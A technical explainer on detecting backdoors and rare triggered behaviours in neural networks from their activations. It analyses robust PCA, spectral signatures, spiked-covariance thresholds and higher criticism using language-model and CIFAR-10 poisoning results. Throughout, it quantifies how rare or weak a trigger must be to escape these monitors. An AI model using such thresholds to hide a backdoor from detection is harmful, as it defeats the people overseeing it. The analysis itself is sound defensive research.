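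With α = 1 and 4,096 coordinates, for example, the top 48 directions carry half of the variance, but reaching 90% takes about 1,680 directions and reaching 99% takes about 3,750. The 48th variance is only 2% larger than the 49th, and the steps after that are even smaller. The analyst therefore has to choose a cut-off, and could reasonably put the "rank" of these activations at 48 or 3,750.

Part of this long tail probably comes from language itself. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives that the variances of token embeddings, the vectors with which a model starts processing each token, inherit the power law that word frequencies follow. Rare tokens therefore occupy the low-variance tail. A defender who discards the tail as noise also discards rare ordinary content and possibly the rare behaviour, but if the defender keeps the tail in the bulk, the bulk is no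 longer low-rank.

### A few tokens can dominate the leading direction

Activations would easily satisfy incoherence if they were drawn from a low-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Xu and colleagues note that μ is then at most of the order of 1 or log(n)/r, whichever is larger, where n is the number of inputs and r is the number of directions in the bulk. With 100,000 inputs, log(n) is about 11.5, so μ would be at most of the order of 1 for any bulk of more than a dozen directions.

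Language models depart from this because a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, which are known as massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that these values are nearly constant, occur at fixed coordinates, and appear mostly on the first token of a text or on delimiters such as punctuation. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to a single layer in each model they studied, where the affected token's values grow by a factor of several hundred. After that layer in Qwen3-4B, the token's activation vector points in nearly the same direction regardless of the input.

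Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove what this does to the singular values. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α now stand for the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

This holds because σ₁² is the largest total squared variation along any direction, and the right-hand side is the total along the first token's direction. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the first has length 1,000 while the others have length 1. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 999, so one direction holds at least 99.9% of the total even if no other token points that way.

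Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The length of that token's activation vector then stayed within twice that of other tokens. The entropy of the singular values, which normally falls to 0.02 bits in the middle layers, stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component of the middle layer carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance across ten models, and 97% in Llama-3.1-8B. Two choices explain most of the apparent contradiction between this result and the finding that the same model's residual stream uses nearly 90% of its dimensions.

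Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose lengths were more than five standard deviations from the mean, because extreme vectors can inflate the variance in some directions. Their effective ranks therefore describe only the remaining activations. This filter is sensible for studying typical tokens, but a defender who used it could discard the evidence of a backdoor that produces unusually long activations.

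The effective rank also depends on whether the formula uses singular values or their squares. Suppose one direction carries 97% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the remaining 3% equally. With plain singular values, as in the formula above, the effective rank is about 2,760. With squared singular values, which are proportional to variances, it is about 1.5. Both versions are valid, but a high effective rank computed from plain singular values does not rule out a single dominant direction.

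Robust PCA can mistake massive activations for the anomalies it is meant to find. Suppose a defender pools 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. Of the 100,000 rows, 100 are first tokens, whose activations are all nearly the same large-norm vector. If the other rows have rank 50, the data has the same structure as in the previous section's backdoor calculation, so Outlier Pursuit flags the first tokens at the same settings that would flag the backdoor.

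Dropping the first token of every text works well in Llama-3.1-8B, where Delisle and Tan report that the leading component's share falls from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, so a defender would have to look for the extreme tokens elsewhere in the text.

If massive activations are a by-product of the architecture, model designers might eventually remove them by changing it. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested this by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answers. The outlier reappeared in the protected channel at the same coordinate as in the working channel. In the models with 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate in the protected channel was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model. The outlier therefore seems easier to shrink than to remove. Shrinking it does little to improve incoherence,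 because leverage depends on how many inputs share a direction, not on how long their activations are.

### Outlier coordinates and anisotropy

Some coordinates, called outlier dimensions, are unusually large across many tokens. They can violate Principal Component Pursuit's incoherence condition on coordinates. If one direction of a rank-50 bulk lies along a single coordinate out of 4,096, the incoherence parameter μ is at least 4,096/50 ≈ 82. Outlier Pursuit has no such condition, so an outlier dimension shared by many inputs doesn't invalidate its recovery guarantee.

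Anisotropy is a broader term for activations that bunch in a narrow cone, so even those of unrelated tokens point in similar directions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a long dispute about its causes, which may include word frequency, the training objective and attention. The paper also notes that some conclusions rest on fragile measures of anisotropy.

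Recovery depends on what causes the cone. If every activation contains the same large offset, the offset adds one direction to the bulk. All inputs share that direction equally, so it is as incoherent as a direction can be, and subtracting the mean removes it anyway. If a few huge tokens create the leading direction, the share of squared variation along it can be just as high, but incoherence fails badly. A defender therefore can't tell which case applies from a report that activations are "highly anisotropic".

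### Rare harmless features

Incoherence can also fail without any extreme values. Suppose an ordinary feature, such as text in an uncommon language, adds a direction to the bulk along which only m inputs vary. The squared entries for those inputs add up to 1, so at least one input has leverage of 1/m or more. Putting this into the condition of Xu and colleagues gives a simple limit:

number of anomalous inputs ≤ (9/121) × m ≈ 0.074m.

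For the theorem to apply, every ordinary direction must be shared by more than 13 times as many inputs as there are anomalies. If 100 inputs contain a trigger, each ordinary direction must be shared by at least 1,345 inputs. If even one ordinary direction appears in only a single input, the theorem allows at most 0.07 anomalies, which means none. Collecting more data from the same source helps only partly, because it adds anomalies at the same rate as it adds inputs to each known rare feature, and it also brings in even rarer features.

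Measurements of learned features suggest that real activations fall well short of the recovery conditions. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counted how often the features of three sparse autoencoders were active on 100,000 new tokens. In the middle of the range, frequency fell roughly as a power law with an exponent between −1.00 and −1.20, and the rarest features were even rarer than the power law predicts.

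If feature frequency follows a power law in rank with an exponent of −1, and the most common feature is active on all 100,000 tokens, the 1,000th would be active on 100 and the 10,000th on 10. With only 10 anomalous tokens in the sample, the recovery conditions require every ordinary direction to be active on at least 135 tokens, so features beyond about the 740th would be too rare.

This argument assumes that a rare feature has a direction that other features do not cover. A network can represent more features than it has coordinates, and the common features may then span the whole space. In that case, the inputs with the rare feature have less leverage, but only because the bulk has full rank, so the rank condition fails instead. A later section covers whether the activations could still distinguish a backdoor from an equally rare harmless feature.

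### Does the noisy guarantee help?

Activations have no exact low-rank part, so the noisy version of Outlier Pursuit applies. It only requires L + C to be within ε of the observed matrix, where ε is an upper bound on the total noise.

If the share of anomalies is within the limit for noisy data, Xu and colleagues show that the solution (L′, C′) is close to some split (L̃, C̃) of the noise-free matrix that has the right bulk subspace and the right anomalous rows:

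‖L′ − L̃‖ ≤ 10√n ε and ‖C′ − C̃‖ ≤ 9√n ε,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, the same measure as for the total noise.

The error bound of 10√n ε is informative only if it is smaller than ‖L̃‖, the error from guessing that L̃ is zero. This requires the squared variation in the noise to be less than 1/(100n) of that in the bulk. The limit is one part in 10 million with 100,000 rows, and one part in a billion with 10 million rows.

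In the power-law illustration, a bulk of 3,750 directions still leaves 1% of the variance as noise, which is about 100,000 times too much. Adding data makes the requirement stricter.

The bound on C is just as loose for a single anomaly. If each row has noise of typical length σ, then ε is about σ√n, and 9√n ε is about 9nσ. With 100,000 rows, the theorem rules out the method missing an anomalous row completely only if that row's distance from the bulk is at least about 900,000σ.

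Lowering the rank of the bulk to satisfy the rank condition increases the noise, because more of the variance falls outside the bulk. At rank 48, with μ = 1, the noisy theorem would allow 18 anomalies per 100,000 rows, but half of the variance would count as noise. At rank 3,611, it allows 0.24 per 100,000 rows, so the sample would need about 411,000 rows for the theorem to cover one anomaly.

These bounds cover the worst possible arrangement of noise. In the simulations described in the previous section, Outlier Pursuit tolerated far more noise than the bounds allow, but the bulk had rank 5. The theory doesn't determine whether the margin would be similar for a bulk with thousands of directions and a long tail, so only tests on real activations can show this.

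### Low-rank variation and low-rank influence

So far, we have used rank to describe how activations vary. Rank can also describe how much they affect the output, and language models do look low-rank in that sense.

The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in a later activation for a tiny change in an earlier one. Its singular values, or gains, are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes in different directions. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of three language models and multiplied each model's Jacobians together to follow a small change from the first layer to the last.

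In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer's Jacobian had an effective rank of about 436, while the product of the Jacobians over all 32 layers had an effective rank of 6.7, out of 4,096 directions. The product's effective rank was 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 in OLMo 3 7B. In OLMo it was about 326 before training, so most of the narrowing happened during training.

These numbers use squared singular values, so they cannot be compared directly with the 3,611 for activations. The other 4,089 directions may still affect the output. A direction with a tenth of the largest gain has only a hundredth of the largest weight in the calculation, but a big enough change along it still alters the output.

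The effect of a direction depends on both its gain and how far activations move along it. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) describes importance as variance times sensitivity, and PCA measures only the variance. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, with a gain of 0.01, and a standard deviation of 0.1 along another, with a gain of 5. Typical movements change the output by 0.1 along the first direction and 0.5 along the second, so the second has five times the effect with one ten-thousandth of the variance.

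GPT-2, an older and smaller model from OpenAI, has an extreme version of this pattern. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions carried 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer, and that removing the variation along them, while keeping the average, barely hurt the model's performance. Keeping only the 32 leading directions, which held 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29 to 269.

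Quemy then pushed the final activations by the same small distance in different directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Pushes along the eight highest-variance directions changed them by 0.12 nats on average, and pushes in random directions by 0.56 nats. Pushes along the eight directions to which the output was most sensitive changed them by 6.0 nats, 50 times as much as pushes along the high-variance directions.

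*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast at intermediate layers. At almost every layer, changes along sensitive directions did orders of magnitude more damage than equally large changes along insensitive ones, and the effective number of sensitive directions was far below the full dimension.

All six models that Quemy tested still needed 70–90% of their final layer's dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of normal. The number needed varied widely by token. In GPT-2, 34% of tokens needed no more than 8 dimensions, while 39% needed more than 128, and rare tokens tended to need the most. Weak directions that barely affect an average are evidently important for uncommon content.

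This means a defender can't judge how much a behaviour matters by how visible it is in the activations. Large movements along a high-variance direction may have almost no effect on what the model does. A trigger can also change the model's output through a shift along a high-gain direction, and this shift may be far too small to affect the leading principal components. If ordinary inputs barely vary along that direction, rescaling the activations by their ordinary variation can still reveal the shift. In the example above, a shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations along the second direction, but along the first it would be hidden by ordinary variation.

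Monitoring only the most sensitive directions would not solve the problem either, because harmless inputs also have to influence the output. If they do so largely through the same few directions, a dangerous behaviour will share those directions with ordinary behaviours.

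## How common and how strong must a rare behaviour be to show in the covariance?

A rare behaviour shows in the covariance of activations only if it shifts them far enough to make up for its rarity. The required shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the behaviour's frequency, so a behaviour that is 100 times rarer has to shift activations 10 times as far. The required shift also depends on how much ordinary activations vary and how much data the defender has.

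### What a rare behaviour adds to the covariance

Suppose a fraction ε of inputs contain a trigger (written γ in the robust PCA theorems). Let Σ₀ and Σ₁ be the covariance matrices of ordinary and triggered activations, and let Δ be the triggered mean minus the ordinary mean. Relative to the mean of all activations, the ordinary mean is at −εΔ and the triggered mean is at (1 − ε)Δ.

Each input's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its own group's mean plus one of these fixed offsets. The cross terms vanish when we average the products, because deviations within a group average to zero. Ordinary inputs therefore contribute (1 − ε)(Σ₀ + ε²ΔΔᵀ) and triggered inputs contribute ε(Σ₁ + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ). Here ΔΔᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is Δⱼ times Δₖ. Adding the two gives the identity that Tran and colleagues use:

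Σ = (1 − ε)Σ₀ + εΣ₁ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ and nothing in directions perpendicular to Δ. In the small table, one input in six contains the trigger and Δ has length 6, so the term adds (1/6)(5/6)(36) = 5. Coordinate 3 has a variance of 5.67, and ordinary variation accounts for the remaining 0.67.

For rare behaviours, ε(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε. A shift ten times the ordinary standard deviation roughly doubles the variance along Δ if 1% of inputs contain the trigger, but raises it by only 1% if one input in 10,000 does.

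### A shift that is large enough for any distribution

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about when this extra variance is enough to find the triggered inputs. Let v be the leading direction of the mixture's covariance, and score each input by its distance from the overall mean along v. They call the two groups ε-spectrally separable if some threshold puts less than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs above it and less than a fraction ε of triggered inputs below it. The lemma states that this holds if neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction and

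‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The proof first shows that v points roughly along Δ. No direction has more variance than v, so the variance along v is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². It is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩², where ⟨v, Δ⟩ is the distance between the two group means along v. Combining the two bounds gives

⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

If ‖Δ‖² is 6σ²/ε and ε is small, the right-hand side is about 5σ²/ε, so the group means are at least about 2.2σ/√ε apart along v.

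The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality: in any distribution, at most a fraction 1/k² of values lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. With k = 1/√ε, at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean. The gap of 2.2σ/√ε is more than twice that distance, so a threshold within it can separate the groups, apart from those outlying values.

The lemma's guarantee still allows many false alarms. With 1,000 triggered inputs in a million, the detector would miss at most one of them but could flag nearly 1,000 ordinary inputs.

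The lemma describes the true covariance, which the defender would know only with unlimited data. For a finite sample, Tran and colleagues raise the requirement to 10σ²/ε and require the number of inputs, n, to be at least on the order of d log(n)/ε, where d is the number of coordinates. The result then holds with a probability of at least 90%. The table uses d = 4,096 and sets the unspecified constant in the sample size to 1.

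| Share of inputs with the trigger | Shift required by the lemma | Shift required with finite data | Inputs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24σ | 32σ | 6.4 million |
| 0.1% | 77σ | 100σ | 74 million |
| 0.01% | 245σ | 316σ | 840 million |

Each row's sample contains 64,000 to 84,000 triggered inputs. The proof needs this many because it estimates the variation within the triggered group from triggered inputs alone. It also assumes that no activation lies more than a fixed multiple of the typical distance from its group's mean, and massive activations can make that multiple very large.

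The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. When planes were labelled "bird", the poisoned pictures moved the overall mean activation by 6.2. If 500 of the 5,500 pictures were poisoned, as in the example that Tran and colleagues plot, the mean of the poisoned pictures was about 68, or 4σ, from the mean of the clean ones. The lemma requires 8σ at that frequency, but the poisoned pictures still stood out clearly along the leading direction.

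### Dominant ordinary directions raise the bar

σ² must bound the ordinary variance in every direction, including those unrelated to the trigger. Suppose ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along all the others, and Δ lies along one of the others. Then σ is 10, and at a frequency of 0.1% the lemma requires a shift of 775, instead of the 77 it would require if σ were 1.

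A detector that uses only the leading direction cannot avoid much of this increase. The variance along Δ must exceed 100 before Δ becomes the leading direction, which takes a shift of about 315. With a smaller shift, the leading direction remains the ordinary one, and triggered inputs look normal along it. The trigger may still dominate the second direction or a later one, as row F does in the small table when its last entry is 6.

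The same calculation gives discouraging results for language models. In the previous section's power-law illustration, with an exponent of 1 and 4,096 coordinates, the leading direction accounts for 11% of the variance, and its standard deviation is about 21 times that of an average direction. For a behaviour with a frequency of 1%, the lemma then requires a shift eight times the typical distance of an activation from the mean. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B before they dropped first tokens. With that share, the required shift is 24 times the typical distance.

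Whitening, which rescales activations so that ordinary inputs vary equally in every direction, removes this penalty. The shift then only has to be large compared with ordinary variation along Δ itself. However, whitening requires a good estimate of the ordinary covariance, which the defender usually gets from a trusted set.

### The threshold in white noise

The lemma gives a shift that is large enough, but not the smallest shift that PCA can find. For that, statisticians use the spiked covariance model, in which the data vary equally in all directions (white noise) except for a few "spikes", directions with extra variance. A trigger in white noise of variance σ² adds a spike of height

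s = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ²,

measured as a multiple of the noise variance.

Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, describe why small spikes disappear. Even if the true variance is the same in every direction, PCA finds some directions with more variance than others, because it searches through the random fluctuations of a finite sample. The measured variances spread out between

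σ²(1 − √(d/n))² and σ²(1 + √(d/n))².

With 4,096 coordinates and a million inputs, √(d/n) is 0.064, so the range is 0.88σ² to 1.13σ². The leading PCA direction will therefore have 13% more variance than average even if the data contain no trigger.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, prove that the largest measured variance separates from this range only if a spike is higher than √(d/n). The condition for a trigger to show is therefore

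ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > σ²√(d/n).

Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data, and they conjecture the same threshold for real data. *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (Johnstone and Yang, 2018) gives the threshold for real data that need not be Gaussian, as long as the average fourth power is finite. This covers a mixture of ordinary and triggered inputs.

A spike above the threshold also affects the direction that PCA reports. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the reported direction and Δ. As d and n grow in proportion, c² approaches

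c² = (1 − (d/n)/s²) / (1 + (d/n)/s)

above the threshold and zero below it. A value of 1 would mean that PCA had found the direction exactly.

Suppose one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, so a sample of a million has 100 triggered inputs. The threshold is then ‖Δ‖² ≈ 0.064σ²/0.0001 = 640σ², or a shift of about 25σ. The last column of the table gives c‖Δ‖, the average distance between triggered and ordinary inputs along the reported direction.

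| Shift | Spike height s | c² | Distance along the reported direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25σ | 0.062 | 0 | 0 |
| 26σ | 0.068 | 0.10 | 8σ |
| 30σ | 0.090 | 0.47 | 21σ |
| 40σ | 0.160 | 0.82 | 36σ |
| 50σ | 0.250 | 0.92 | 48σ |

At 25σ, PCA gives no information about the trigger. At 26σ, the direction it reports is still poorly aligned with the shift, but the shift is so large that its small component along that direction separates the groups. The formulas describe the limit of very large samples, so with only 100 triggered inputs the change would be more gradual than in the table.

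The model allows several spikes, and each has to pass the threshold separately. A few strong ordinary directions therefore don't hide the trigger from a defender who examines every spike. But the rest of the variance has to be flat. Johnstone and Yang cite extensions to non-flat noise, which have different thresholds, so the 25σ figure does not apply directly to a language model whose variances follow a power law.

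### Why the lemma and the threshold give different answers

At a frequency of 0.01%, the required shift is 245σ under the lemma and 25σ under the spiked model. Both shifts scale as 1/√ε at low frequencies, so with a million inputs and 4,096 coordinates they always differ by a factor of about 10.

The difference arises partly because the lemma and the spiked model make different assumptions. The lemma has to hold for any distribution with variance at most σ², including one in which a fraction ε of ordinary inputs lie 1/√ε standard deviations from the mean. If ε is 0.01%, that distance is 100 standard deviations, where Gaussian noise would have essentially no inputs. The spiked model rules out such cases by assuming white noise.

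The lemma guarantees that a detector can sort nearly all individual inputs correctly, while passing the threshold only means that PCA's direction is better than a random one. This difference matters most for more common behaviours. At a frequency of 1%, the threshold is only 2.5σ. Gaussian groups that far apart overlap, so even a defender who knew Δ exactly would misclassify some inputs. A cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary inputs would catch about 59% of triggered ones, so a sample of a million would produce 9,900 false alarms and 5,900 correct detections.

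More data lowers the threshold because it helps PCA find the direction. With 100 million inputs, the threshold at a frequency of 0.01% falls from 25σ to 8σ. The lemma's requirement stays the same, because more data doesn't move the triggered inputs farther from the ordinary ones.

### Why rarity helps robust PCA

The Outlier Pursuit theorems require anomalies to be rare, while the results above require them to be common. These requirements don't conflict, because the two methods use the anomalies differently.

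Robust PCA estimates the ordinary structure, then looks for rows that do not fit it. Anomalies distort that estimate, so the method works better when there are fewer of them. Once the estimate is right, it can test each row separately, and without noise even a single row with a tiny departure is detectable. A spectral signature instead requires the anomalies together to add enough variance along Δ to make that direction visible. Each anomaly adds only a little, so the total falls as they become rarer.

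The simplest way to judge rows separately is by their distance from the mean. If the noise is white with variance σ² in each of 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance of an ordinary input averages 4,096σ², with a standard deviation of about 90σ². A shift Δ adds ‖Δ‖² to this average. A cut-off that flags about one ordinary input in a million is about 444σ² above the average, so a shift of 21σ is enough to catch half of the triggered inputs, however rare they are.

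| Share of inputs with the trigger | Triggered inputs in a million | Shift needed for PCA to find the direction | Shift needed to catch half by distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2.5σ | 21σ |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8σ | 21σ |
| 0.01% | 100 | 25σ | 21σ |

In this example, pooling inputs with PCA can detect a smaller shift than checking each input separately only when the sample contains more than about 140 triggered inputs.

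Real activations vary in length much more than white noise does, which weakens the distance check. Tran and colleagues found that activations from clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially in length but were clearly separated along the leading direction.

### Looking beyond the variance

PCA uses only variances and covariances, but a rare, large shift changes the shape of a distribution more than its variance. Kurtosis is one measure of shape. It is the average fourth power of deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher if a few values lie very far from the mean.

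The 25σ shift at a frequency of 0.01%, which was just too weak for PCA to detect in white noise, raises the variance along Δ by only 6% but raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 38. The variance depends on ε‖Δ‖², while the fourth moment gains a term close to ε‖Δ‖⁴, so a large shift can make up for much greater rarity.

The defender still has to find the direction. Projection pursuit methods search for directions along which the data look unusual by some measure, such as kurtosis. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (Mao and Wein, 2021) analyses a fast version of this idea on data with one hidden direction, which is active in only a fraction ε of inputs but has the same overall variance as every other direction. PCA cannot pick out the hidden direction in such data, which resemble whitened activations.

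Their method gives each row a weight equal to its squared length minus roughly the expected squared length. It then computes a weighted version of the covariance matrix and takes its leading direction. Rows in which the hidden direction is active tend to be longer, so they count for more. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Mao and Wein prove that the method works when

d × ε is much smaller than √n.

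For 4,096 coordinates (d) and a million inputs (n), ε has to be well below 24%. A broad class of similar methods provably fails when d × ε is much larger than √n, and it has been conjectured that no efficient algorithm would succeed there.

This condition becomes easier to meet as ε falls, but only because the model keeps the variance of the hidden direction fixed. A feature active in 0.01% of inputs must then reach about 100σ when active. If a backdoor's shift is fixed instead, making the backdoor rarer does not make the condition easier to meet.

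Fourth powers are also very sensitive to other extreme values. In a sample of a million, one input 100σ from the mean adds 100 to the average fourth power, which is 3 for Gaussian data of unit variance. A massive activation or a rare harmless feature can therefore produce the same kind of signal as a backdoor.

### Detecting a behaviour without finding the inputs

A defender may sometimes be able to tell that a sample contains anomalies without being able to identify them. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reviews methods for this problem. It starts with N scores, most of them from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small fraction ε have mean τ instead.

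Their statistic, called higher criticism, checks whether there are more high scores than chance would produce. For each score, the analyst computes a P-value, the probability that an ordinary input would score at least as high. With the P-values sorted from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎ and so on, the statistic is the largest value of

√N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

usually over the smaller half of the P-values. The numerator compares the share of P-values at or below p₍ᵢ₎ with the share expected by chance, and the denominator adjusts for random variation. The method takes the maximum because the analyst does not know in advance which cut-off will reveal the excess.

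Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, with a fraction ε = 0.1% shifted upward by τ = 2 standard deviations. Over 100 repetitions, the statistic's values were well separated from those in data with no shifted scores. Counting the scores above 3 shows why. Chance alone would put about 1,350 scores there, with a standard deviation of about 37. The shifted scores raise the count to about 1,507, which is more than four standard deviations higher. But only about 159 of those 1,507 scores come from shifted inputs, so a defender who investigated all of them would find that roughly nine in ten were ordinary.

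This shift is much smaller than the 8σ that PCA needs at the same frequency and sample size. But the comparison favours higher criticism, which starts with a single score for each input. A defender would already need a suitable direction, whereas PCA has to find one among thousands.

Donoho and Jin also divide combinations of rarity and weakness into regions where detection is easy, difficult but possible, or impossible with any test. A defender who finds nothing may be dealing with a behaviour in the last region.

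The P-values are also reliable only if the ordinary distribution is known very accurately. Donoho and Jin had to rescale the scores in gene-expression data because the theoretical distribution may not match the real one. In the example above, if the ordinary standard deviation were 1.02 instead of 1, about 285 more ordinary scores would exceed 3, which is more than the 157 that the rare behaviour adds.

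### What happens when researchers make a behaviour rarer

In the test by Zhong and Raghunathan described in the first section, PCA separated harmful prompts containing the trigger from clean prompts when 313 prompts contained the trigger, but not when 10 did. Both times, the clean set consisted of 313 harmful prompts and 313 similarly worded benign ones, and the activations came from the start of the model's reply.

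The mixture formula helps explain this result. With 313 triggered prompts, ε is one third and ε(1 − ε) is 0.22. With 10, ε is 1.6% and ε(1 − ε) is 0.015, so the trigger adds about one fourteenth as much variance. The difference between harmful and benign prompts also adds variance, which can push the trigger out of the leading directions. In the larger sample, two thirds of the prompts are harmful, so that difference has the same factor of 0.22 as the trigger. In the smaller sample, its factor is 0.25 and the trigger's is 0.015, so the trigger's shift has to be four times as long as the harmful–benign shift to add as much variance.

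The experiment used a single model and short, carefully matched prompts, and Zhong and Raghunathan expect real inputs to be noisier. Ten prompts in 636 (1.6%) is also much more frequent than the one in 10,000 used above. PCA's failure at 1.6% therefore suggests that it would do poorly on a realistic mix of user prompts unless the shift were much larger.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, also report a large drop in performance for rare concepts, but they measured something different, namely how well several methods detect 500 concepts in passages of text, using activations from two of Google's open Gemma-2 models. They first tested equal numbers of passages with and without each concept. They then added 3,600 passages without it, which reduced the share of positive examples to about 1%. In both tests, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score.

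These tests produced the F1 scores quoted in the first section, which fell sharply for both PCA and sparse autoencoders. But Wu and colleagues fitted PCA's direction only to training passages that contained the concept, and used the same direction in both tests. PCA's drop therefore can't be evidence that rarity made the direction harder to find.

Changing the share of positive examples lowers F1 even if the detector stays the same. If π is the share of positives, R the share of them that a detector catches and f its false positive rate, then

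F1 = 2πR / (πR + (1 − π)f + π).

A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 when half the examples are positive and 0.02 when 1% are. PCA's scores of 0.695 and 0.038 are only slightly better. Even a detector that catches 90% of positives and flags 10% of negatives falls from an F1 of 0.90 to 0.15 at the same threshold when positives become this rare.

AUROC allows a closer comparison because it does not depend on the share of positives. Wu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.652 for PCA and 0.695 for sparse autoencoders. The table gives the best F1 a detector with each AUROC could reach if its scores for positive and negative passages were normally distributed with equal variance.

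| | Balanced, reported | Balanced, calculated | 1% positive, reported | 1% positive, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.695 | 0.68 | 0.038 | 0.05 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.702 | 0.69 | 0.239 | 0.06 |

The base rate alone can account for essentially all of PCA's drop. Sparse autoencoders did about four times better on the 1% test than this calculation predicts. One likely reason is that their features are inactive on most passages, so a high threshold produces few false alarms for the concepts they capture. The comparison is rough because the reported numbers are averages over many concepts, and a method may detect some well and others not at all.

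A method that used labelled examples found the concepts in the activations with an average AUROC of 0.942. It estimated Δ directly by subtracting one group's mean from the other's. PCA did poorly mainly because the direction of greatest variance was usually not the direction of the concept.

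## Did planted backdoors in image classifiers leave a spectral signature?

In the 2018 experiments that introduced this approach, planted backdoors did leave a spectral signature, a trace in the leading directions of the covariance of activations. The trace was usually strong enough to identify nearly all the poisoned images, which made up about 5% or 9% of the affected class. When later researchers planted fewer poisoned images, the trace was often no longer in the leading direction, and a defender could then recover it reliably only by first estimating how clean activations vary.

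### The 2018 algorithm and its results

Tran and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Their algorithm has seven steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned images.
2. Take the images with one label and record their activations at a late layer.
3. Subtract the mean activation for that label from every row.
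4. Find the leading direction of the centred activation matrix.
5. Score each image by its squared position along that direction.
6. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

If the assumed maximum is 250 planted images, the algorithm removes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean if the attacker planted only 250. Accuracy on clean test images still stayed at 92–93% after retraining.

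The researchers tried 18 combinations of classes and triggers, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images (5% and 10% of the class's clean images). The table gives three of them. Its last column shows how often a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake on triggered images.

| False label | Poisoned images | Backdoor success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Clean network |
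|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

With 250 poisoned images, one round of removal caught all of them in 9 of the 18 attacks and left at most 57 in the others. With 500, it caught all of them in 11 attacks and left at most 7 in the others. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a clean network, even in the attack where 57 poisoned images remained.

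The method worked best on the backdoors that succeeded most often. In attacks with 250 poisoned images, it missed at most one of them when the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time. Of all the attacks in the table, it missed the most poisoned images in the one with the lowest success rate.

The algorithm relies on poisoned images differing from clean ones more than clean ones differ from each other. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", which increased the variation among clean images. They then planted cars labelled as pets and, separately, pets labelled as cars. The algorithm removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. It left at most six poisoned pets in the other eight, and after retraining no backdoor succeeded more than 0.3% of the time.

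The same method failed on raw pixels, even without the random flips and shifts that would otherwise have moved the trigger around the picture. A one-pixel trigger barely changes an image, but it predicts the false label perfectly during training, so the network learns to amplify it. Training therefore creates the signature in the later layers, and a defender can't find it by inspecting the data alone.

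### Why it worked where the lemma's condition failed

Planes labelled "bird" stood out even though their shift was only about half what the separability lemma requires. That comparison assumes that 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned and that the published singular values are those of the centred activation matrix.

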